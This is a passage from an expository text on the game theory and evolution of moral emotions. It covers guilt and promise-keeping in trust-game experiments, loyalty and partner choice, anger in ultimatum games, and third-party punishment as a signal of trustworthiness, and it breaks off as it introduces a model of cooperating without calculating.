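Economists have a precise model of the deterrent. It belongs to psychological game theory, in which a player's payoff can depend on what people believe as well as on what they do. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg proposed the general version in 2007, and Chang and Smith, in *Social Emotions and Psychological Games*, explain it. A player feels guilty to the extent that his actions leave his partner with less than she expected:

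guilt = max(partner's expected payoff − partner's actual payoff, 0)

utility = own material payoff − *θ* × guilt

The number *θ* measures how sensitive the player is to guilt. He cannot observe what his partner expected, so he has to rely on his own estimate.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested the idea in a version of the trust game. If the trustor stays out, both players get 5 dollars. If she goes in, the trustee can either take 14 dollars and leave her nothing, or roll a die. If he rolls, he gets 10 dollars whatever the result, and she gets 12 dollars unless the die comes up 1, in which case she gets nothing. A roll is therefore worth 10 dollars to her on average.

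Suppose the trustee thinks she put the chance of his rolling at *τ*. She then expected 10*τ* dollars, and he disappoints her by that amount if he doesn't roll. Taking the 14 dollars is worth 14 − 10*θτ* to him, and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if *θτ* is greater than 0.4. His sensitivity *θ* therefore has to exceed 0.4 if he thinks she was certain he would roll, 0.8 if he thinks she gave it an even chance, and 4 if he thinks she gave it one chance in ten.

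This kind of guilt commits people more strongly when others expect it to keep them honest. A trustee whom nobody expects to be honest would feel little guilt about cheating, so suspicion tends to be self-fulfilling. Trust can be too, and a promise may be enough to move two people from suspicion to trust. If a trustee's promise raises the truster's expectations, and the trustee knows it has, he will feel worse about breaking it, which gives the truster a reason to believe it.

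### Do people keep promises that nobody can check?

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with students in California, who played it once with an anonymous partner in the same room. In some sessions, the trustee could first send the trustor a written message. The trustee chose without knowing whether the trustor had gone in, and the choice counted only if she had. In other sessions, staying out paid each player 7 dollars instead of 5.

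| Value of staying out | Messages from trustees? | Trustors who went in | Trustees who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | No | 56% | 44% |
| 5 dollars | Yes | 74% | 67% |
| 7 dollars | No | 23% | 25% |
| 7 dollars | Yes | 47% | 49% |

Messages from trustors to trustees, which the experimenters tried only with the 5-dollar option, did not make trustees more likely to roll. But across the two treatments with trustees' messages, 79 percent of trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise. This gap may partly reflect who chose to promise, since a trustee who means to cheat can avoid promising anything. Comparing sessions with trustees' messages to sessions without messages avoids this problem, and the share who rolled was still higher with messages, at 57 percent compared with 34 percent.

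The trustees' beliefs also fitted the theory. After everyone had chosen, the experimenters asked trustees to guess how likely the trustors who went in had thought a roll was, and paid them for accuracy. Trustees who rolled made higher guesses than those who did not in every treatment. When messages were possible and staying out was worth 5 dollars, the two groups' average guesses were 73 percent and 45 percent.

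One prediction from the formula failed. A trustor who cares only about money should give up a certain 7 dollars only if she thinks the chance of a roll is above 70 percent, compared with 50 percent when she gives up 5. Going in should therefore show greater confidence when she gives up 7 dollars, and guilt should then make trustees more faithful. But trustees rolled less often when the trustor had given up 7 dollars than when she had given up 5. Without messages, the trustors who gave up 7 dollars put the chance of a roll at only 36 percent on average, so they were probably not going in for the money alone, and their decision was weak evidence of what they expected.

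The experiment is good evidence that people keep promises when they cannot be caught. A trustor who received nothing could not tell whether the trustee had chosen not to roll or had rolled a 1. The experimenters could see the choices, but *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated double-blind. Trustees who cared only about their reputation would have had no reason to roll.

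The experiment is much weaker evidence that promise-keepers earn more. Of the 48 trustees who promised to roll, 38 kept their word and 10 broke it. The published counts imply that trustors chose to trust 30 of the 38 promise-keepers and 8 of the 10 promise-breakers, about four fifths of each. The written promises won trust, but trustors could not use them to tell which trustees would keep their word.

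With the 5-dollar option, a trustee who promised and rolled could expect to earn about 9.60 dollars, given how often trustors responded to promises by going in. One who made no promise and did not roll could expect 9.50, and one who promised and then cheated could expect 13.25. Guilt therefore left trustees about as well off as if they had said nothing and cheated, and much worse off than if they had lied. The result shows that keeping a promise can pay better than breaking it only if the promise comes with some other evidence of character. It doesn't rule out an advantage for guilt in ordinary life, because these trustors had no conversation, face or past record to go on.

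### One's word, or the other person's hopes?

A promise both commits the speaker and raises the listener's expectations, so Charness and Dufwenberg's results fit both a dislike of breaking one's word and a dislike of disappointing people. The beliefs they measured don't settle which explanation is right, because a trustee who intends to roll may simply assume that others can predict it. His intention would then explain his belief, rather than his belief explaining his intention.

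Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, designed an experiment to separate the two. In each round, pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll the die if they were picked to decide. A computer then picked one member of each pair to choose between keeping 14 euros and rolling the die, with the same payoffs as in the American experiment. Before the choice, it gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages that the new partner had exchanged with someone else. The partners did not know whether there had been a switch.

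A decider with a new partner therefore often faced someone who expected a roll because another person had promised one. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time when they kept the same partner, but only 54 percent of the time when they had a new partner to whom somebody else had made the promise. They believed that both kinds of partner had similar expectations, so if they had only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the two rates should have been similar. These deciders rolled almost as often, 52 percent of the time, for new partners who had received no promise, although they knew that those partners expected less.

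Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. He pointed out that guilt could still be the motive if people feel guilty about failing in an obligation rather than about disappointing an expectation. Unlike in a trust game, nobody in his game decided whether to trust. Both partners usually made promises, so their exchange resembled a mutual agreement more than an attempt to win someone's confidence. This difference may matter because expectations may count for more when a person has taken a risk because of them. In his data, deciders who thought that their partner expected them to roll were more likely to do so, though again their intention to roll may explain that belief.

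The difference affects how well guilt works as a commitment. Someone who only dislikes disappointing people can free himself by lowering their hopes, for instance by warning them that things may not work out, but someone who dislikes breaking his word stays bound until the other person releases him. The second commitment is stronger and more personal. Most of Vanberg's deciders honoured a promise to the person they had made it to, while a stranger with equally high hopes did no better than a stranger with none.

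Two other kinds of evidence connect this behaviour to guilt itself. *Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) used questionnaires to measure how prone people are to guilt, and found that this predicted fair treatment of a partner even after taking beliefs and promises into account. Chang and Smith describe a brain-imaging study in which trustees who returned what they thought their partner expected had more activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions associated with negative feelings. The insula response was larger in people who said they would have felt guiltier about returning less. Chang and Smith add that these regions are active in about 40 percent of all brain-imaging studies, so the scans are weak evidence about guilt in particular. The questionnaire result is more useful to the commitment account, which depends on guilt being a lasting trait that differs from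 person to person.

### What an apology has to cost

The experiments do not show how guilt could have spread. Evolutionary models can help, but they represent behaviour, not feelings, as O'Connor (2019) explains in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*. If a model shows that selection favours apologising after a breach, then selection also favours whatever feeling makes people apologise. Psychological evidence is needed to identify that feeling as guilt.

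Her main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes defect by mistake. Players who answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection do well against cheats, but one mistake between two of them can start a long series of retaliations. An apology could end it. But if apologising requires no sacrifice, a cheat can defect, apologise and defect again, and it soon makes no sense to accept anyone's apology.

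Apologies that require a sacrifice can deter people who would fake them. Take the payoffs from Frank's model, and suppose that after a breach the partner will defect until she receives an apology. A cheat who fakes an apology earns 6 instead of 2 for one round, then has to apologise again. He gains 4 each time if apologising requires no sacrifice, so the partner would have no good reason to believe him. A sincere apology restores cooperation, so the player earns 4 instead of 2 in every remaining round. If each apology takes 5 from the player's payoff, the cheat loses 1 each time, while the sincere player comes out ahead as long as at least three rounds remain. This would explain why guilt drives people to do things that hurt them, such as making expensive amends or accepting punishment.

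But the sincere player also loses the 5. O'Connor reports that when apologies must involve a large sacrifice, guilt may be unlikely to evolve, even though a population that already had it would keep it. The problem shrinks if people can sometimes tell real remorse from fake. Suppose that in the example the partner sees through half of all fake apologies and accepts every sincere one. A fake apology then gains only 2 on average, so requiring any sacrifice above 2 would deter it.

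O'Connor doubts that guilt evolved mainly as a signal, because, unlike anger or fear, it has no characteristic facial expression or posture. This is a problem for Frank's argument from the blush. On her account, visible remorse reduces how much people must give up when they apologize, but that sacrifice is still the main thing that makes apologies credible. Guilt then benefits people mainly where they deal with the same partners for a long time and others reciprocate and punish. She thinks many of these conditions held in early human groups. Her models leave out culture, which strongly affects what people feel guilty about.

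### Why guilt has to take notice of the partner

Someone who makes amends to everybody will also make amends to people who go on cheating her. Cimpeanu and colleagues studied this problem by simulating a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of guilt. A player with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever she has defected. A player with social guilt feels guilty only if her partner also feels guilty about defecting, and finding this out lowers her payoff. The model represents the pain of guilt as a further loss of payoff. Some guilt-prone players respond to guilt by cooperating from then on, while others keep defecting. The population also contains players without guilt, who always cooperate or always defect.

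Suppose that in a ten-round game a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gives her partner 2, loses 1 when she feels guilty, and loses 0.1 each time she checks her partner's feelings. A player with non-social guilt who meets an unemotional defector defects in the first round, feels guilty and cooperates for the remaining nine. She ends with −10 and the defector with 18. A player with social guilt notices that the defector feels nothing, so she keeps defecting and loses only 1 point, from ten checks. When two players with social guilt meet, both defect in the first round, feel guilty and then cooperate, and each ends with 7.9, while two unemotional defectors would each end with 0.

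In a population where anyone can meet anyone, social guilt can therefore spread against defectors if checking reduces a player's payoff by a small enough amount. Non-social guilt can then replace it, because players with non-social guilt don't lose payoff to checking and so get 8 when they meet other guilt-prone players. Once non-social guilt is common, defectors exploit it and take over, until social guilt spreads again.

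Social guilt and cooperation also depended on how painful guilt was, and both peaked when guilt lowered a player's payoff by roughly as much as cooperating did. If guilt is much milder, players do better by feeling guilty and continuing to cheat. If it is much more painful, guilt-prone players lose too much from feeling guilty about their first defection. Unemotional cooperators then spread, followed by the defectors who exploit them.

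Cimpeanu and colleagues then let players deal only with their neighbours in a network. Both kinds of guilt survived under a wider range of costs. Non-social guilt did best in networks where a few players had very many connections, and it became common there when cooperation brought large benefits. Clusters of cooperative and guilt-prone neighbours protected it from defectors. As in Alger and Weibull's model, these players do well because of whom they meet, not because anyone trusts them more.

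The model is more about repair than commitment, since every guilt-prone player begins by defecting and guilt only changes what she does next. It also leaves out the most dangerous mimic, a player who shows guilt without suffering it. Players with social guilt would start cooperating with this player and get nothing in return. Conditional guilt prevents exploitation only to the extent that people can tell real remorse from fake, which is the accuracy problem discussed in the previous section.

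Punishment alone could also have produced a feeling that restrains people, even if no one chose partners by their character. In *Normative Feeling* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2025), simulated agents draw on a shared resource, and selection shapes how their moods affect how much they take. When the agents merely compete, they evolve to take more when in a bad mood, and the resource collapses. When they can punish those who take too much, they evolve to take less when in a bad mood, which by then usually means that someone has punished them. A bad mood could later restrain them even when no one has punished them. The mood in this model is much simpler than guilt.

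### The friend who does not recalculate

Guilt protects a partner from being cheated, but a partner can also suffer when the other person leaves, even if no promise is broken. In 1996 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described a form of this danger, which they called the banker's paradox. Banks prefer to lend to people who are likely to repay, but the people who most need a loan are often the least likely to repay it. Our ancestors would have faced the same difficulty when they were ill or injured, because they needed help most when they were least likely to be able to repay it.

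Suppose that helping a friend through a bad month takes 3 units of effort, and that a healthy friend has a 90 percent chance of one day returning a favour worth 8 units. The expected return is 7.2. If he is so ill that the chance falls to 20 percent, the expected return is only 1.6, which is less than the effort, and a friend who calculates will stop helping. He then loses her help just when he can't manage without it. A friend who doesn't redo the calculation is far more valuable to him, so he has reason to prefer her even if she has less to offer in good times.

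Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people also protect themselves by becoming hard to replace, for example by having unusual abilities or by understanding a friend better than others do. A friend who would lose a great deal if I died has a reason to keep me alive even after calculating their own interests, so they need no commitment. Feelings of loyalty matter when the sick friend is replaceable and the healthy one stays anyway.

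This kind of loyalty is hard to judge in advance, because fair-weather friends and true ones behave alike while things go well. Tooby and Cosmides thought that people therefore pay close attention to who helped them in a crisis. They also suggested that people with safe modern lives face few crises, so they may have many friends without knowing which ones would stay.

Frank's account of love addresses the risk that one partner will leave for someone better. Nobody can meet every possible spouse before choosing one, so a more suitable person may always appear later. Yet many of the best things couples can do, such as having children or moving to another country for the other's career, turn out well only if both stay. Suppose a cautious relationship is worth 7 to each partner. Investing in it raises this to 10 if the relationship lasts, but lowers it to 3 for the investor if the other person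 leaves. Investing is worthwhile only if the chance of being left is below three in seven.

A contract can reduce the risk, as a lease does for a landlord and a tenant. But it cannot make a reluctant spouse affectionate, and Frank thought that love gives better security. A man who stays because his wife is the best candidate he has found so far will leave when he finds a better one. If he loves her, he is attached to her in particular, so meeting someone with better qualities gives him much less reason to leave. He can still be choosy at first, because the commitment only requires that he stop comparing her with others once they have begun to depend on each other.

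### Do people want loyal partners?

If loyalty wins partners, people should prefer those who are willing to help over those who have more to give. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, explain when this preference makes sense. In their model, cooperation ends sooner with a partner who is able but less willing. Suppose that helping uses up 1 unit each round, the able partner gives 5 and the willing one gives 3. A cooperator nets 4 a round from the able partner and 2 from the willing one, so she should choose the willing one if that relationship will last more than twice as long. A cheat gets only one round of help from any partner before the partner retaliates, so he should always choose the able one.

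Choosing the willing partner is therefore evidence that the chooser is a cooperator. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested whether people draw this conclusion. They told 87 students about two people who had shared money, one who gave 50 dollars out of 250 and another who gave 25 out of 50. When asked whom they would like to receive money from, 66 percent picked the richer person, who had given more money but a smaller share. The students then read about two others who had faced the same choice, and 68 percent preferred to deal with the one who had picked the more generous person. Even among students who had picked the richer person themselves, the figure was 67 percent. Students rated the one who chose the more generous person as more moral and less competent.

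The pattern held when real money was at stake. Of 99 people recruited online, 69 percent chose the able partner, but 72 percent preferred someone who had chosen the willing one. In later studies, people who chose willing partners gave away more money and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a measure of how manipulative someone is. People were also more inclined to choose willing partners for long relationships than for short ones.

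These results support the claim that people look for signs of steadfastness and that those signs are somewhat informative, but they do not show people being loyal. Choosing a generous partner at the outset is different from staying with one after a better offer arrives, and in the model that choice benefits the chooser in the long run. People also adjusted their choices to how much their reputation stood to gain, as they would if they wanted credit for valuing loyalty more than they wanted a loyal partner. Most participants chose the richer person themselves, even though they wanted a partner who would pass that person up.

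### Loyalty to groups, and its cost to outsiders

Groups face a version of the same problem. A team, a striking union or an army unit can often succeed only if its members stay when each would do better to leave. If members expect others to leave, they have even more reason to go first. A visible attachment to the group could prevent this, and people form such attachments easily. O'Connor mentions experiments in which researchers divided strangers into groups by something as arbitrary as a coin toss, and the strangers still favored their own group. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite findings that people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders.

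Members give up little by favouring their group in such experiments, so the results don't show whether they would stay when leaving would benefit them. Mark van Vugt and Claire Hart tested this more directly in *Social Identity as Social Glue* (2004) by offering members of laboratory groups a chance to leave. Members who identified strongly with their group were keener to stay even when leaving was attractive. Their loyalty seemed to come mainly from an extremely favourable view of the group, and much less from a belief that abandoning it would be wrong. This evidence suggests that group loyalty partly removes the temptation to leave by making the alternative look worse than it is, whereas guilt only outweighs the temptation to cheat and leaves the profit as attractive as before.

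The same distortion makes loyalty dangerous. Someone who sees her group too favourably will underestimate its faults as well as the attractions of leaving. More generally, a person who has stopped weighing whether to stay does not respond to a better offer, but she may also fail to respond when her husband becomes violent or when she learns that her employer is hiding a lethal defect. Loyalty that depended on the other side's conduct would be safer, much as social guilt is safer than guilt towards everyone. A wife could then ignore more attractive men and still leave a husband who mistreated her.

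This condition protects the loyal person but not outsiders. The formula for guilt includes the partner's expectations and payoff, but no one else's. Suppose a contractor bribes an official to approve an unsafe building. The contractor has to pay first and cannot sue if the official does nothing, so he is in the trustor's position. An official who would feel guilty about taking the money without approving the building is the better person to bribe, and his conscience leaves the building's future tenants worse off. A criminal gang likewise prefers members who would be ashamed to inform on it.

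Partner choice favours whatever partners want from one another, which often includes partiality. A friend who always helps wherever she can do the most good offers no security to someone who will soon be a poor use of her help. The commitment account can therefore explain why people feel bound to those they have made promises to or shared their lives with. It gives much less reason to expect them to feel bound to strangers, who have no influence on their choice of partners.

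## Anger and outrage: threats that are carried out at a loss

Carrying out a threat usually harms both sides, whereas keeping a burdensome promise at least benefits the other person. When a responder in the ultimatum game rejects an offer of 1 euro out of 4, she loses 1 euro and the proposer loses 3. Kindness might explain why a trustee returns money, but it can't explain this rejection, because a kind responder would accept the 1 euro and let the proposer keep the rest. A selfish responder would accept it too. If the two will never meet again, the responder's threat to reject is believable only if she is willing to lose money to hurt the proposer, and anger could make her willing.

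### From provocation to a better offer

When someone wrongs a person, she becomes angry and retaliates, even though retaliating leaves her worse off. If others foresee this, they treat her better to begin with.

Chang and Smith explain a model of anger, by Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, that resembles the model of guilt in the previous section:

frustration = max(payoff expected at the start − best payoff still possible, 0)

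utility = own material payoff − *θ* × frustration × other player's material payoff

Here *θ* measures how prone the player is to anger. If a responder expected 2 euros and is offered 1, her frustration is 1. Accepting is worth 1 − 3*θ* to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects if *θ* is greater than one third. If she expected only 1 euro, she feels no frustration and accepts, whatever her *θ*. In this model, people who have learned to expect little are easy to exploit. Chang and Smith describe an experiment that fits this, in which players who had become used to generous offers were more likely to reject middling ones than players used to low offers.

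A responder's anger at low offers can fail to get her a better one for several reasons. If the proposer doesn't foresee her anger, he offers 1, she rejects it, and both get nothing. They also get nothing if he is committed too, being too proud to offer more than 1 when she won't accept less than 2, even if each knows exactly what the other will do.

People may also get angry at someone who did nothing wrong. In the simplest version of the model, a frustrated player wants to hurt the other player regardless of who caused the frustration. Chang and Smith mention evidence that police reports of domestic violence rise after local professional football teams lose unexpectedly. This kind of anger deters nobody, because the victims could not have avoided it by behaving better. In more refined versions of the model, players get angry only at people whose actions or intentions were to blame.

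How often others must foresee anger for it to be worthwhile depends on what the angry person gives up. Suppose proposers offer 2 euros to responders they recognise as committed and 1 to everyone else. A committed responder rejects 1, so she earns 2 when recognised and nothing otherwise, while an easygoing one always earns at least 1. Commitment then pays only if proposers recognise it more than half the time. If the usual offer is 0, a committed responder loses nothing by rejecting it, so even occasional recognition is enough. Akdeniz and van Veelen's view that occasional better treatment is enough therefore holds only in the second case.

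### What responders are angry about

In decades of ultimatum games, responders have rejected offers of about a fifth of the money roughly half the time, and smaller offers even more often. They might do this because they are angry at the proposer, or because they dislike ending up with less than someone else. Only anger should depend on how the division came about.

Akdeniz and van Veelen describe two variants of the game that separate these motives. In an experiment by Sally Blount, responders rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. Armin Falk and colleagues found that responders rejected an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal than when he could have offered half. Responders were therefore reacting partly to the proposer's choice. We would expect this if anger evolved to influence proposers, since it cannot influence a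 computer or improve an offer that was already the best available. But responders still rejected some of these offers, so a dislike of unequal results may explain some rejections.

In a third variant, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues let responders reject only their own share, while the proposer kept his. Some responders still rejected offers even though this increased the inequality, which makes dislike of inequality an even less likely explanation. The result is also hard to reconcile with the theory of anger. The formula above predicts that these responders would accept, because rejecting lost them money and could no longer hurt the proposer. Perhaps people reject insulting offers out of a more general refusal to go along with bad treatment, even when refusing doesn't cost the proposer money as it does in the ordinary game.

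The offers people find insulting also vary between societies. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that participants from rich industrialised countries demanded more, on average, than people in almost any of 15 small-scale societies. The differences were mostly of degree, and they suggest that culture strongly influences the expectations that anger depends on.

### Do angry faces make threats believable?

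Anyone can say they will walk away from a bad offer. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether an angry face makes such a threat more believable. They asked 870 people online to propose how to split a dollar. Each proposer first read a woman's demand for 50 or 70 percent of the money and watched a short video in which she looked either angry or neutral. Proposers offered more to the angry woman when she demanded 70 percent, but her expression made no difference when she demanded half.

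Reed and DeScioli argue that anger made a difference only when proposers would otherwise have doubted the responder's demand. Responders often reject offers of less than half anyway, so a demand for half is believable without an angry face. Reed and DeScioli take this as evidence that anger works by making threats credible. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a proposer who was simply intimidated would also have had no reason to offer more than the half the responder asked for.

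The woman in the videos was an actress who posed both expressions and had no decision to make. Reed was surprised that a faked expression worked, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*. Proposers also offered more when told that the angry face belonged to a typical responder and not to their own partner. The experiment therefore shows that mimicking anger can bring better offers, but not that people who look angry would really reject low ones.

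*Predictably Angry* (van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues, 2014) tested whether real rejecters look different. The experimenters photographed 131 students before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game. Proposers had 9 euros and could offer either 5 or 2. All 62 students offered 5 accepted, and 20 of the 69 offered 2 rejected. The experimenters then showed 304 observers at another university pairs of students who had received the low offer, one of whom had rejected it. Observers picked the rejecter almost 55 percent of the time from photographs with neutral expressions. From short silent videos, they were right 51.7 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Observers did better, at roughly 60 percent, with the quarter of rejecters who had become angriest.

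Observers could have reached 69 percent by always choosing the person with the more asymmetric face. But with only 20 rejecters, this pattern could easily be peculiar to the sample.

Accuracy of 55 percent would not make anger profitable in this game. Suppose half of the responders who accept low offers receive the generous offer of 5 euros anyway. Those who accept low offers then average 3.50 euros. Rejecters earn either 5 euros or nothing, so they would need to receive the generous offer 70 percent of the time to match that average. If the facial signs are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, proposers who read them as well as these observers did would make the generous offer to only about 57 percent of rejecters. With the higher accuracy found for the angriest rejecters, the figure would still be only about 64 percent.

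A person's record is probably more informative than a neutral photograph. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an ultimatum game by Fehr and Fischbacher in which proposers could see which offers from others a responder had accepted or rejected. Responders set higher minimum demands when proposers could see their record, so some were trying to look tougher than they were. Others rejected low offers even when nobody would find out. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that a reputation for toughness is worth faking only if some people really are tough.

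### Anger on behalf of others

A victim who retaliates may be protecting herself against similar treatment, but in a group, the benefits of retaliation spread to other people. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied retaliation in groups in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Group members could contribute money to a common fund. Each contribution returned more than its value to the group as a whole, but less than its value to the contributor. Members could then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who had contributed little. Many paid, although they would not meet that person again, and contributions were higher than when nobody could punish. Chang and Smith report that players in similar games felt angrier when someone contributed far less than normal, and that their anger led them to pay for punishment.

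Such punishment is called "altruistic" because it benefits the people the offender meets next, if he has learned to contribute. But a commitment to punish can also benefit the punisher. Suppose four people have 20 euros each, and every euro contributed returns 40 cents to each of them. Three contribute everything. The fourth would gain 12 euros by keeping his money, but his contribution would be worth 8 to each of the others. One of the three is committed to fining him just over 12 euros if he keeps it, which would cost her a little over 4. She gains 8 whenever he foresees the fine and contributes, and loses about 4 whenever he doesn't. Her commitment therefore benefits her if it works in more than about a third of cases, even if she never meets him again.

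Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that players in laboratory games usually learn nothing about one another beforehand. Most punishment experiments therefore cannot show whether being known as a punisher benefits the punisher.

Victims seem to care mainly about how the offender treated them. In two studies reported in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, players punished 47 and 64 percent of the partners who had cheated them. Whether those partners were also willing to cheat other people made no difference to punishment, although players in the first study did trust known cheats less. This is hard to explain if victims punish to uphold a general norm.

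Outrage on behalf of others needs a separate explanation, because an onlooker has not been wronged. Onlookers may be committed to protecting particular people. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite a study by Helen Bernhard and colleagues in which onlookers' punishment depended on whether the victim, rather than the offender, belonged to their own group. This fits loyalty to the victim better than an attempt to improve the behavior of one's own group.

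Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, propose that onlookers also punish because it makes them attractive partners. Their model includes trustworthy people, who do best by cooperating when trusted, and exploitative people, who do best by cheating. They assume that trustworthy people more often lose little by punishing. One reason is that trustworthy people have more partners, who can protect them if the offender retaliates. Another is that whatever makes honesty profitable, such as repeated dealings with people who return favours, may also reward them for protecting others.

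Suppose half the population is trustworthy and half is exploitative, and someone choosing a partner gains 1 from a trustworthy person and loses 2 to an exploitative one. If she chooses at random, she loses 0.5 on average. Suppose also that punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40 percent of trustworthy people but only 10 percent of exploitative ones. Then 80 percent of punishers are trustworthy, and she gains 0.4 on average by choosing one. Only 40 percent of non-punishers are trustworthy, and she would lose 0.8 on average by choosing one, so she accepts only punishers.

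Suppose that people can also help victims, and that helping is easy enough for 80 percent of trustworthy people and 10 percent of exploitative ones. If how easy someone finds helping is independent of how easy they find punishing, someone who punishes but doesn't help has only a 47 percent chance of being trustworthy. The chooser would lose about 0.6 on average by accepting them, so she does better to ignore punishment and look for people who help. The model therefore predicts that punishment should lose much of its value as a signal when people can also help.

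Jordan and colleagues tested this prediction online. In the first stage, participants had the chance to pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person, to share money themselves, or both. In the second stage, another player saw what they had done and decided how much to send them in a trust game.

| Act | Was the other act possible too? | Share who did it | Extra share of money sent to them | Extra share they returned |
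|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | No | 41% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Punishing | Yes | 30% | 4 points | None |
| Helping | No | 81% | 39 points | 25 points |
| Helping | Yes | 82% | 37 points | 22 points |

The last two columns show the difference, in percentage points, between people who punished or helped and people who did not. The results closely match the prediction. Punishers were more trusted and more trustworthy when they had no opportunity to help. When they could help, punishing barely predicted either outcome, whereas helping still predicted both.

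A second experiment tested whether people trusted punishers or merely feared them. Players again sent punishers 16 points more than non-punishers in a trust game, but offered them only 3 points more in an ultimatum game, where a punisher might retaliate against a low offer. Outrage on behalf of others therefore seems to benefit people more as evidence that they will treat a partner well than as a threat.

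The experiments do not test the model's central assumption, that trustworthy people lose less by punishing. Jordan and colleagues relied on participants' existing inclinations and did not vary what participants stood to gain or lose by punishing or being trustworthy.

### How reliable is punishment as a signal?

Przepiorka and Liebe (2016), in *Generosity is a sign of trustworthiness*, found a different result in a laboratory. People who punished a selfish division of money were no more trustworthy than people who did not, and other participants did not trust them more. Participants placed less trust in victims who punished than in victims who did not. Generous people were both more trusted and more trustworthy.

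A larger online study partly supports Jordan's result. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) gave onlookers 50 cents. Some groups could spend most of it on punishing a selfish person, and others could spend most of it on helping the victim. Onlookers who spent more on punishment were more likely to be chosen as partners, received more money in a trust game and returned a larger share of it. But onlookers did not clearly spend more when someone would choose between them than when someone would only see what they had done. Most (57.6 percent) spent nothing on punishment. Only about half the onlookers answered every question about the rules correctly, so misunderstanding may have hidden some competition.

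Punishment can also reflect badly on the punisher, who may care about fairness or may enjoy hurting people. Helping the victim is probably a clearer sign of goodwill. Batistoni and colleagues cite evidence that people who punish offenders instead of compensating victims tend to score higher on measures of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

Experimenters may also overestimate how much people want to punish, because they often give angry participants only one way to respond. In the standard ultimatum game, a responder can object to an offer only by destroying the money. In Jordan's experiment, the share of onlookers who punished fell by about a quarter when they could also help. *Why we don't always punish* describes a study in which people could respond to an unfair division by compensating the victim instead of punishing. When participants picked partners for a trust game, 82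 percent preferred onlookers who had compensated the victim. Participants were more willing to pick onlookers who had punished than victims who had punished. By contrast, 73 percent preferred victims who had accepted an unfair offer for themselves, but only 45 percent preferred onlookers who had accepted one on someone else's behalf.

The case for outrage as a signal is therefore strongest where an onlooker has no better way to show her character. That may be common outside the laboratory, since people often hear about a wrong too late to help the victim. But Akdeniz and van Veelen mention Levitt and List's argument that laboratory settings exaggerate any behaviour people see as following a norm. The experiments are better evidence of what people think of punishers than of how often people punish.

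### Fixed sums, feuds and partners who can leave

Whether anger does good depends on what the angry person demands, since a commitment to retaliate can help an extortionist as well as a tenant with an abusive landlord. In the ultimatum game, such a commitment only changes how a fixed sum is divided, but in the group game above it made everyone's contributions safer.

A commitment to retaliate can deter attacks, but it can also prolong feuds. Suppose each of two families answers an attack with probability *r*. An outsider who would gain 1 from attacking and lose 2 if the family retaliated is deterred when *r* is above one half. But if one family mistakes an accident for an attack, it may retaliate. This is a real attack, which the other family may answer in turn, and the threat of a reply deters neither family because both are committed to retaliating. One accident then leads to an average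 of *r*/(1 − *r*) further attacks, which is one if *r* is 0.5 and nine if *r* is 0.9. If both families always retaliate, the feud never ends. Raising *r* therefore deters outsiders with more to gain, but also increases the average number of attacks that follow each mistake.

People sometimes retaliate more than deterrence requires. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a repeated game by Anna Dreber and colleagues in which players could respond to a cheat by ceasing to cooperate, which was enough to deter cheating. They could also pay to hurt the cheat more, and some did so and ended up worse off. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that these players were acting on a desire for revenge that evolved for single encounters.

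Partner choice limits how far such dispositions can spread, because it works against people who readily reject offers. A proposer with 4 euros keeps 3 if he deals with a responder who accepts 1, but only 2 if he deals with one committed to rejecting anything less than 2. The committed responder earns twice as much per deal, so she comes out ahead only if proposers choose her more than half as often as the other responder. A responder who insisted on 3 would leave the proposer with 1, giving him even more reason to go elsewhere. Competition for partners could therefore help explain why people do not demand ever larger shares.

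Outrage on behalf of others is less of a handicap, because it threatens a prospective partner only if he means to mistreat someone. This fits the experiments in which people avoided victims who punished but were more accepting of onlookers who did. A quick temper over wrongs to oneself should be most useful where the other side cannot leave, as with relatives, people in villages with few outsiders, or shopkeepers who pay for protection.

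## Why the commitments take the form of rules

People commonly experience moral requirements as rules. They think they have to keep a promise because it is a promise, and many would take offence at the suggestion that they should first work out whether it was worth keeping. Philosophers call such a judgment deontological because it treats an act as required or forbidden for being the kind of act it is, even where breaking the rule would have better results. Guilt, loyalty and anger could instead work case by case. A person could weigh each promise as it came due and break it only when that would bring an exceptional gain. She would nearly always act like someone who kept every promise, and she would do better on the rare occasions when she didn't.

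The rare occasions when someone would gain by breaking a commitment may be the ones when her partner has most to lose. If he can tell that she calculates whether to keep her commitments, he may refuse to deal with her even though she has never let him down.

### The envelope game

People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and wary of one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) presents a model in which this wariness makes sense.

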